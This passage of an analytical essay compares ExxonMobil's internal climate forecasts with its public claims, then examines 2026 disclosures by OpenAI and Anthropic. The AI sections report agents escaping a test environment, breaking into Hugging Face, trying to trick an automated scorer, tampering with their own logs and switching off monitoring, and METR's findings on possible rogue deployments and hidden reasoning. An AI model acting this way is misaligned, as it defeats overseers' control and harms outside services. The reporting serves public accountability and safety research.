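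More broadly, ExxonMobil questions its critics' motives. Its *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) traces the allegations to a 2012 meeting of activists and lawyers in La Jolla, California, and to money from the Rockefeller family's charities. The charities acknowledge their role, and their representatives wrote in The New York Review of Books that they hoped the Columbia reporting would build support for strong climate policies. Their funding helps to explain why reporters investigated Exxon's past and not, say, a steel company's, but it has no bearing on whether Black briefed the management committee.

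### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Comparing a temperature forecast with later temperatures takes much less judgement than deciding whether a sentence expresses doubt. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched the company's internal documents and peer-reviewed publications for every forecast of both global temperature and CO2 (or another measure of the warming influence). They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists modelled 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

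The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They did this in two ways, because a forecast can fail for two reasons: the modeller may misjudge how strongly the climate responds to CO2, or how much fuel people will burn. The simpler method compares the warming per decade. The other corrects for the amount of CO2 by estimating its warming influence, or "forcing", in watts per square metre:

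forcing = 5.35 × ln(later CO2 ÷ starting CO2)

Doubling CO2 gives a forcing of about 3.7. The researchers then calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling:

implied warming = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ forcing)

In an example with invented numbers, a modeller expects CO2 to rise from 340 to 440 parts per million and the planet to warm by 1°C. CO2 actually reaches only 410, and the planet warms by 0.73°C, so the forecast warming was well off. But the forecast forcing (the extra energy trapped by the added CO2) was 1.38 watts per square metre and the actual forcing was 1.00, so both the forecast and the outcome imply about 2.7°C of warming for a doubling of CO2. The error came from the modeller's estimate of emissions, not from their understanding of how the climate responds.

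A projection counted as a match if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of statistical error. By the simple method, 10 of the 16 projections matched (63 per cent), and after the correction 12 did. Of the six misses by the simple method, two forecast too much warming and four too little. Several projections were variants of the same graph with different emissions. Counting each graph or table once gives 10 matches out of 12 (83 per cent) by the simple method and 9 out of 12 after the correction.

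A vague forecast can match almost anything, so the researchers also gave each one a skill score:

skill = 1 − (the forecast's error ÷ the error from assuming no warming at all)

A model's skill score measures how much smaller its error is than the error from assuming no warming. If assuming no warming would have missed by 0.9°C and a model missed by 0.3°C, the model's skill is 67 per cent. Exxon's 16 projections also averaged 67 per cent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 per cent. An earlier study found an average of 69 per cent for 18 academic and government projections. Hansen's three forecasts from 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming so much that it did worse than assuming none. On average, the company's projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade and the independent ones 0.19°C.

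Being right in hindsight does not prove that anyone at Exxon was confident at the time. The stronger evidence is how uncertain the company's scientists said they were. Their margin of error was about 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for academics, and it left no room for a future without human-caused warming. Supran and colleagues compare this research with what the company and its chief executives said in public:

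| Subject | Company research | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Projections about as skilful as those of independent scientists | In 2013 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called models "not competent" |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, with a median estimate of 2000 | In 2004 ExxonMobil said uncertainty still limited judgements about the human role |
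| Global cooling | A 1977 briefing forecast a "super-interglacial", hotter than any time in 150,000 years | In 1997 Raymond recalled that some of the people now predicting warming had once predicted an ice age |
| How much carbon people can burn while limiting warming to about 2°C | Five studies from 1982 to 2005, broadly in line with modern estimates | No warning to investors or the public that the researchers could find |

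ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, answered that the company's understanding "developed along with that of the broader scientific community" (Michigan Public, *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt*, 2023). The study supports him on that point, because Exxon's scientists knew about as much as academics did. Academics were publishing what they knew, so Exxon is a good example of a company disputing in public what its own experts accepted, rather than of one keeping a secret. The forecasts concern average warming, so they show little about what executives believed about the worst outcomes. The evidence for those beliefs is a handful of passages like the one on the Antarctic ice sheet.

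### Other companies and industries

Supran and colleagues list dates by which other parts of the industry knew that fossil fuels might warm the planet. The dates range from the 1950s for the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, to the 1980s for Shell. The evidence for them varies widely.

- Total, the French oil company, has the best-documented record after Exxon's. Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Benjamin Franta used archives and interviews for a peer-reviewed history that appeared in 2021. They found that Total's staff had received a warning of potentially catastrophic warming by 1971 and that the company was promoting doubt by the late 1980s. In the late 1990s it accepted the science in public while favouring delay. The 1971 warning appeared in the company's own magazine, so Total was not hiding it then.
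- The American Petroleum Institute heard from the physicist Edward Teller at an industry conference in 1959 that CO2 could melt the ice caps. A guest's speech is weak evidence of what his hosts believed. A report that the institute commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute in 1968, which also warned about CO2, is better evidence.
- Shell's staff wrote a confidential report on the greenhouse effect in the 1980s and estimated the company's own share of global emissions. That is strong evidence of knowledge. But in 1991 Shell released an educational film warning about climate change, which makes a contradiction harder to establish for those years.
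- The evidence for coal includes an article in a trade journal from 1966. It shows that one industry researcher understood the problem and was willing to publish.
- For the electric utilities, the main source is a collection of documents beginning in 1968 by the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that campaigns against the industry's conduct. The documents can be genuine and the selection still one-sided.
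- News reporters uncovered the work of climate scientists at General Motors and Ford. Some of these scientists published their findings, so their work is better evidence of knowledge than of concealment.

### What the courts have decided

ExxonMobil won an important case in 2019, when Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that New York State had failed to prove that the company deceived investors about what climate change would do to its finances. The state's attorney general had begun investigating ExxonMobil in 2015, and the company says that his focus moved from climate science to how it accounted for the cost of future climate policies. According to Michigan Public, Ostrager praised the company's "culture of disciplined analysis" and wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

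The judgment does not clear the advertorials, because it concerned different statements to a different audience. But it is evidence against assuming that a company that misled newspaper readers also misled its shareholders. Investors can sue, and they check a company's numbers more closely than newspaper readers check a graph in an advertorial.

Cities, counties and states have brought many other cases over the effects of warming itself, often accusing oil companies of deceiving the public. Estimates of their number range from about two dozen to nearly 60. The most important in late 2026 is *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor for part of the cost of wildfires, floods and drought. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court.

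The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 5 October 2026. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that the justices considered whether federal law prevents a state court from hearing the case, not whether Boulder's allegations were true. The companies and the Trump administration argue that pollution crossing state borders is a federal matter. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for deceptive marketing and is not trying to regulate emissions.

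Justice Brett Kavanaugh seemed to favour the companies' argument. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to those against tobacco and opioid companies, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026). Other justices doubted that the appeal should have reached the Court so early. Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, and CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* notes that a 4–4 split would let Boulder's case continue. Aspen Public Radio expected the ruling to take several months.

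Lower courts disagree about whether these cases can proceed. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Maryland's highest court dismissed three of them in 2026 and that a federal appeals court had earlier rejected New York City's, while Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu's proceed. These rulings are about which law applies, so they are not evidence for or against the charge of deception. They do affect what evidence could emerge, because a trial would let Boulder's lawyers demand internal files and question witnesses under oath. A broad ruling for the companies could prevent this in dozens of places at once.

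### How far Exxon's files generalise

Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because its research programme was well documented and its files contained the largest public collection of forecasts. These were good reasons to study the company, but they do not show that it was typical. Exxon funded unusually ambitious research, which produced many records, while a rival that avoided studying climate change would have left almost none. To find out how common the behaviour was, researchers would have to choose fossil-fuel companies without knowing what was in their files.

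It is even harder to say how the public would have responded to a franker account. Karen Sokol, a law professor at Loyola University New Orleans, told Michigan Public that consumers, investors and policymakers would have taken a different path if Exxon had raised the alarm. That is plausible, since a warning from an oil company would have been harder to dismiss as environmentalists' exaggeration. But President Johnson's science advisers warned about CO2 in 1965, as did the National Academy of Sciences in 1977, and Hansen's testimony made headlines in 1988.

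The company's files record what managers read and what they paid to print, so they cannot show what newspaper readers believed. Neuendorf made the same objection to the 2017 study. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment in which reading an ExxonMobil advertorial changed how important people thought an issue was. Researchers can no longer test the more important question of how readers in 1997 would have responded if the newspaper had printed Exxon's own forecast in place of the advertorial.

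## AI companies' incidents and what they told the public

AI companies are too young for their archives to have become public the way Exxon's has. The nearest substitute is a company's reconstruction of an accident it had to investigate, which records what its staff saw and when, so readers can compare that with what the company was telling them at the time. The fullest example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. They belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could hack.

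The breach was not a catastrophe, since nobody died and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. But California's SB 53 lists escape from a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, so an escape during testing is evidence about how large that risk is. If OpenAI hid or played down the escape, it kept that evidence from the public.

### The Hugging Face breach

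OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and it intended to keep the models off the open internet. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew then | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI | 26 August |
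| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop | 26 August |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have administrator-level control of an internal system | Incident responders, who take the system offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July | 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
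| 19–20 July | OpenAI follows up an alert on its own network and finds signs that its agents were responsible | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Before September | Agents write to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki | OpenAI | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| By 16 November | OpenAI counts more than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI, then California's attorney general | 16 November, from California |

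OpenAI says it disclosed the breach "the very next day", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is correct counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found the evidence. But the disclosure came eight days after the attack ended and eight weeks after staff noticed agents on the internet in May. The public did not learn what staff had noticed until three months later.

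The speed of the July disclosure is weak evidence of candour, because OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

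OpenAI's later admissions about May and June are better evidence in its favour. Outsiders had no obvious way to discover that a team had seen agents online in May, or that on-call staff had let a test continue two weeks before the attack. OpenAI published both facts and conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. Metz and Stone built their Bloomberg story around that admission. A company that hid whatever it could would not have made it. But state officials were demanding records by then, so OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway.

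The statement of 21 July is harder to defend. OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier sightings. As The Record pointed out, it also did not say what data the agents had accessed or for how long. Readers could easily have thought that the isolation first failed that month. But OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and its August report says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communications in early July. If the people who approved the post already knew what had happened in May, they understated the problem. If they did not, the omission was a failure of internal communication, which is worrying for different reasons.

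OpenAI's account of the agents' motives was also milder than that of its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI wrote in July, and again in August, that the agents broke in to find the answers to their test. The reviewers told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting the answers as honestly earned. They also put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions, which is more alarming than cheating alone. Still, OpenAI had asked for the review and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and the reviewers' 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one, so anyone could compare them.

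### What officials have complained about

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. According to Park, in the news site Forkast, Iowa's attorney general led the all-Republican group, and its letter told OpenAI to preserve evidence that the states might need for a lawsuit. Alabama also sent its own subpoena that month. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says it was an internal prototype it never meant to release, so officials' accounts need checking as much as companies' do.

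On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agents' campaign had been "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed. Blumenthal (2026) also objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing. That objection has some basis, since OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This left out the sightings in May and June, although OpenAI described those itself.

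A day later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, report that he accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and asked it to answer 16 questions by 1 October. He said it was "reckless" to decide against more drastic action once staff knew that the agents had gone rogue.

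The August report's omissions include the name of one affected service, which it calls "Organization 1", and the prompt, the written instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. The label shows readers that OpenAI is withholding a name, but few would notice that the prompt is missing. Forlini did, and OpenAI did not answer her question about it. If the prompt told the agents to stay inside the test and they left anyway, the models are more dangerous than if it told them to win by any means.

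California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in August, then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public before the breach by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies, and that it has since refused to give investigators details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with already public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders.

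The complaint makes most of its claims on "information and belief", the legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. It alleges only that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and the charge of concealment depends on which it did. The complaint is milder than OpenAI's own report in one respect, because it repeats OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas the report says that a team had seen agents online in May.

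### The 80 incidents

The complaint's most widely quoted line is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The total was therefore new, but much of what lay behind it was not:

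- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A week later it added that agents had used four accounts on four other services in the same attack, and "a few" more in other tests.
- On 26 August it described how agents had taken control of parts of its own infrastructure. The complaint lists this among its examples.
- On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported the wiki episode.
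- At the start of October OpenAI said that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this covered notices sent by 26 September.
- Also in early October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The state quotes this report against it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

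The complaint also cites an intrusion in June, when an agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. It says that OpenAI and outsiders identified such cases only after the Hugging Face attack, so the public cannot have learned of this one before mid-July and may have learned much later.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be a break-in, or an agent opening a web page that it should not have been able to reach. The number of organisations affected doesn't show how many attacks there were either, since a single attack can affect several of them, as the Hugging Face one did.

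On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had been finding "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations. The two figures cover different things, and Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that staff were searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, so the reported count would rise during an honest review. It would also rise if the company already knew the larger number and released it gradually. Only dated internal tallies could distinguish these explanations, and California's lawyers have reason to ask for them.

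### Whether OpenAI has been transparent, and whether California singled it out

OpenAI denies the charges. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, describing "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", meaning activity that goes against the developers' intentions. Pusateri added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI also denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. Both sides may be describing the same conduct, since a company can give many briefings and still hand over few documents.

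The record partly supports the claim of transparency. OpenAI presented findings at a security conference on 5 August, three weeks before its full report, and told the audience that the trouble had begun in May. Many of California's examples come from what OpenAI published. This gives other companies a reason to be cautious about disclosure, because a frank report on their own failures may help prosecutors build a case against them. They would have an incentive to disclose only if courts punished silence more severely than the failures themselves.

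The wiki episode is the strongest evidence against OpenAI. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement reproduced by Engadget, it said it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be reported in publications such as system cards, while it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

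That may well be true, since companies have routines for reporting break-ins and had none for an agent that fills somebody's abandoned website with messages. Still, OpenAI told the public about the incident that Hugging Face had already found and not about the one that nobody had found yet. Outsiders discovered the second only because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. Agents that misbehave inside a company's own network leave no public record, so outsiders' discoveries are a poor guide to how much goes unreported. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment, and Pusateri has since listed it among the steps the company has taken. Some safety researchers doubted from the start that a voluntary scheme would be enough, according to Fortune (2026).

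OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. NPR reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have been. OpenAI has also described an incident at Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking abilities, in which an OpenAI model gained access to a third party's website. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents in the same test environment involving other labs.

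NPR's account of the Anthropic and Meta cases doesn't give enough detail to establish whether those companies were faster or more candid than OpenAI. It omits the number of incidents and the dates on which each company noticed an incident, told those affected and told the public. It does not mention Google, so Pusateri's "every major AI lab" goes further than the cases NPR names. OpenAI's record looks worse partly because more of it is visible. Hugging Face published its own technical account, outside reviewers saw transcripts, and a state with subpoena power asked for a total. If investigators asked the other companies for their totals, the answers would show whether OpenAI is unusual. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, has opened an industry-wide investigation, which Myrow warns could take years.

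### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face breach, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the product's dangers (Fortune, 2026). The complaint is more than 80 pages long and makes ten claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). The alleged harms include self-harm, violence, addiction and dangerous errors that OpenAI "actively downplayed".

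Near the start of its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges "upon personal knowledge" what OpenAI and Altman said in public, and "upon information and belief" everything else. The state can document the reassuring statements, but its claims about what the company knew privately are, for now, allegations it hopes to prove, whereas historians of Exxon had written evidence of both what that company said and what it knew.

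By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They say the chatbot hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later committed a mass shooting at a school.

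These accusations are grave, but they concern harm to individual users and the people around them, as in a case about a dangerous drug or car. A company might be careless with warnings about that kind of harm and scrupulous with warnings about mass death or lasting damage to a society. If the states obtain internal warnings that OpenAI's executives read and then contradicted, those would be evidence of the company's habits, but they would not show that OpenAI had hidden a catastrophic risk.

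### A private finding against a public claim

The closest parallel at OpenAI to the oil companies' memos and advertorials is the contrast between what the team saw in May and the company's assurances about containment. To establish the parallel fully, California would need an assurance dated between 26 May and 21 July, and evidence that whoever approved it knew what the team had seen. The 21 July statement comes close because it described the test environment as "highly isolated", but it also announced that the isolation had failed.

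Another difference is that Exxon and Mobil disputed the danger itself, while OpenAI has emphasized it. California's own complaint says that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The states instead accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its own safeguards. A company following its incentives would probably make the same claims, but so would an honest company that believed in the danger and overrated its precautions.

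No court has ruled on any of these claims. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that one possible benefit of the California case is a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over documents during discovery. Myrow, who has covered many suits against Silicon Valley companies, adds that this depends on OpenAI and the state not settling before trial.

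## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' confidential risk evidence

Since 2025 a few AI companies have let outsiders read some of their confidential files, which a lawsuit can take years to open. METR, one of the two non-profits that reviewed the Hugging Face breach, has read confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports alongside the public ones. It can compare the two within months and question the people who wrote them, whereas historians of Exxon made that kind of comparison decades late, using whichever memos had survived. METR is therefore well placed to notice if AI companies privately believe the risks are much worse than they admit.

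However, the public sees only METR's description of the confidential version, and the company usually has some control over that description.

### The terms of access

METR's typical agreement lets the company remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR may tell readers that the company did so and whether any finding depends heavily on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) sets out these terms at the top. In Pozen's terms, METR can turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because readers learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. For example, after METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions.

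Some agreements have given companies more control over what reviewers publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

The least restrictive terms date from 15 October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня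 співробітників*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The reviews of Anthropic that METR published up to early November fell under the older agreements.

### The reviews from October 2025 to May 2026

The first review concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic wrote a pilot report on this risk as practice for duties it might take on under its own safety policy. The company concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

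METR read the full text of Anthropic's report, a critique by another team at Anthropic and samples of test data. Anthropic also asked METR to judge the extent of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic had marked each one in place. The only ones that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1.

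In the most revealing case, questions from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down and still have them. METR asked Anthropic how much of this training pressure it had applied, and Anthropic first said the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

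Anthropic's first answer was more reassuring than the evidence, but it looks like a mistake, because the company found the contrary evidence and handed it over. The answer might have gone into the final report unchallenged if nobody outside had asked. To check for misrepresentation, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had managed only one such interview by the time it published, and it could not directly verify the figures for computing power. Given these limits, a company determined to deceive METR could probably have done so.

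METR agreed that the risk was low. In March 2026 it reached the same conclusion about the newer Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its assessment and getting answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). This time it found several of the supporting claims weak. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which may make them behave better than usual, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

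METR's harshest criticism, in May, was of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. That part covers the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI until people can no longer keep it safe. Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe by this route very low and cited a survey of its staff. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it.

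METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's published evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic marked no redactions in this section, although the section relied partly on non-public evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. One miscounted answer is too small an error to suggest a motive. Anthropic seems to have been overconfident, giving a weak argument for a conclusion that was probably true.

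Also in May, METR published a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what could be disclosed, and wrote a public report that none of them had the right to approve. It concluded that in February and March the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made these deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May.

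METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions noted in its text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report adds that METR mentioned only redactions it subjectively judged highly relevant, and had a fairly high bar for contesting them. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. A complaint from METR is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one.

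The reviews up to this point count against the idea that companies were hiding a much more alarming view of the risks. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but increasingly doubted the arguments for it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, was frank in places. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before anyone there noticed. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, partly because its models now did so well on the tests that the results were not very informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was speeding up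 its research significantly, but not yet doubling its speed.

Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

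METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. According to Zvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR published the rest on 5 November.

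The main figure that survived comes from an Anthropic index that combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, they rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

METR judged overall, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about that estimate. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

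On the same day METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

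METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier ones. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. In the invented example, if Anthropic's normal rate was 13 points a year, 19 points would be a speedup of only about 1.5 times. On the other hand, METR might have underestimated the pace, because some growth rates had recently risen further and Anthropic may automate more of its research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

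The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's.

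In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real research work than test scores suggest, and that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. If he is right, an index built from tests would overstate the danger, and Anthropic's August report may have been more accurate than METR's interpretation of it.

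### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

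The roadmap argument is serious, and resembles the case for not publishing the location of a crack in a dam. It is a reason to withhold the causes of the acceleration, such as which research methods are working, but not the speed. Anthropic largely kept to that distinction in November, when METR was able to publish its estimate of the speed. The argument fits the August report less well, because that report understated the speed.

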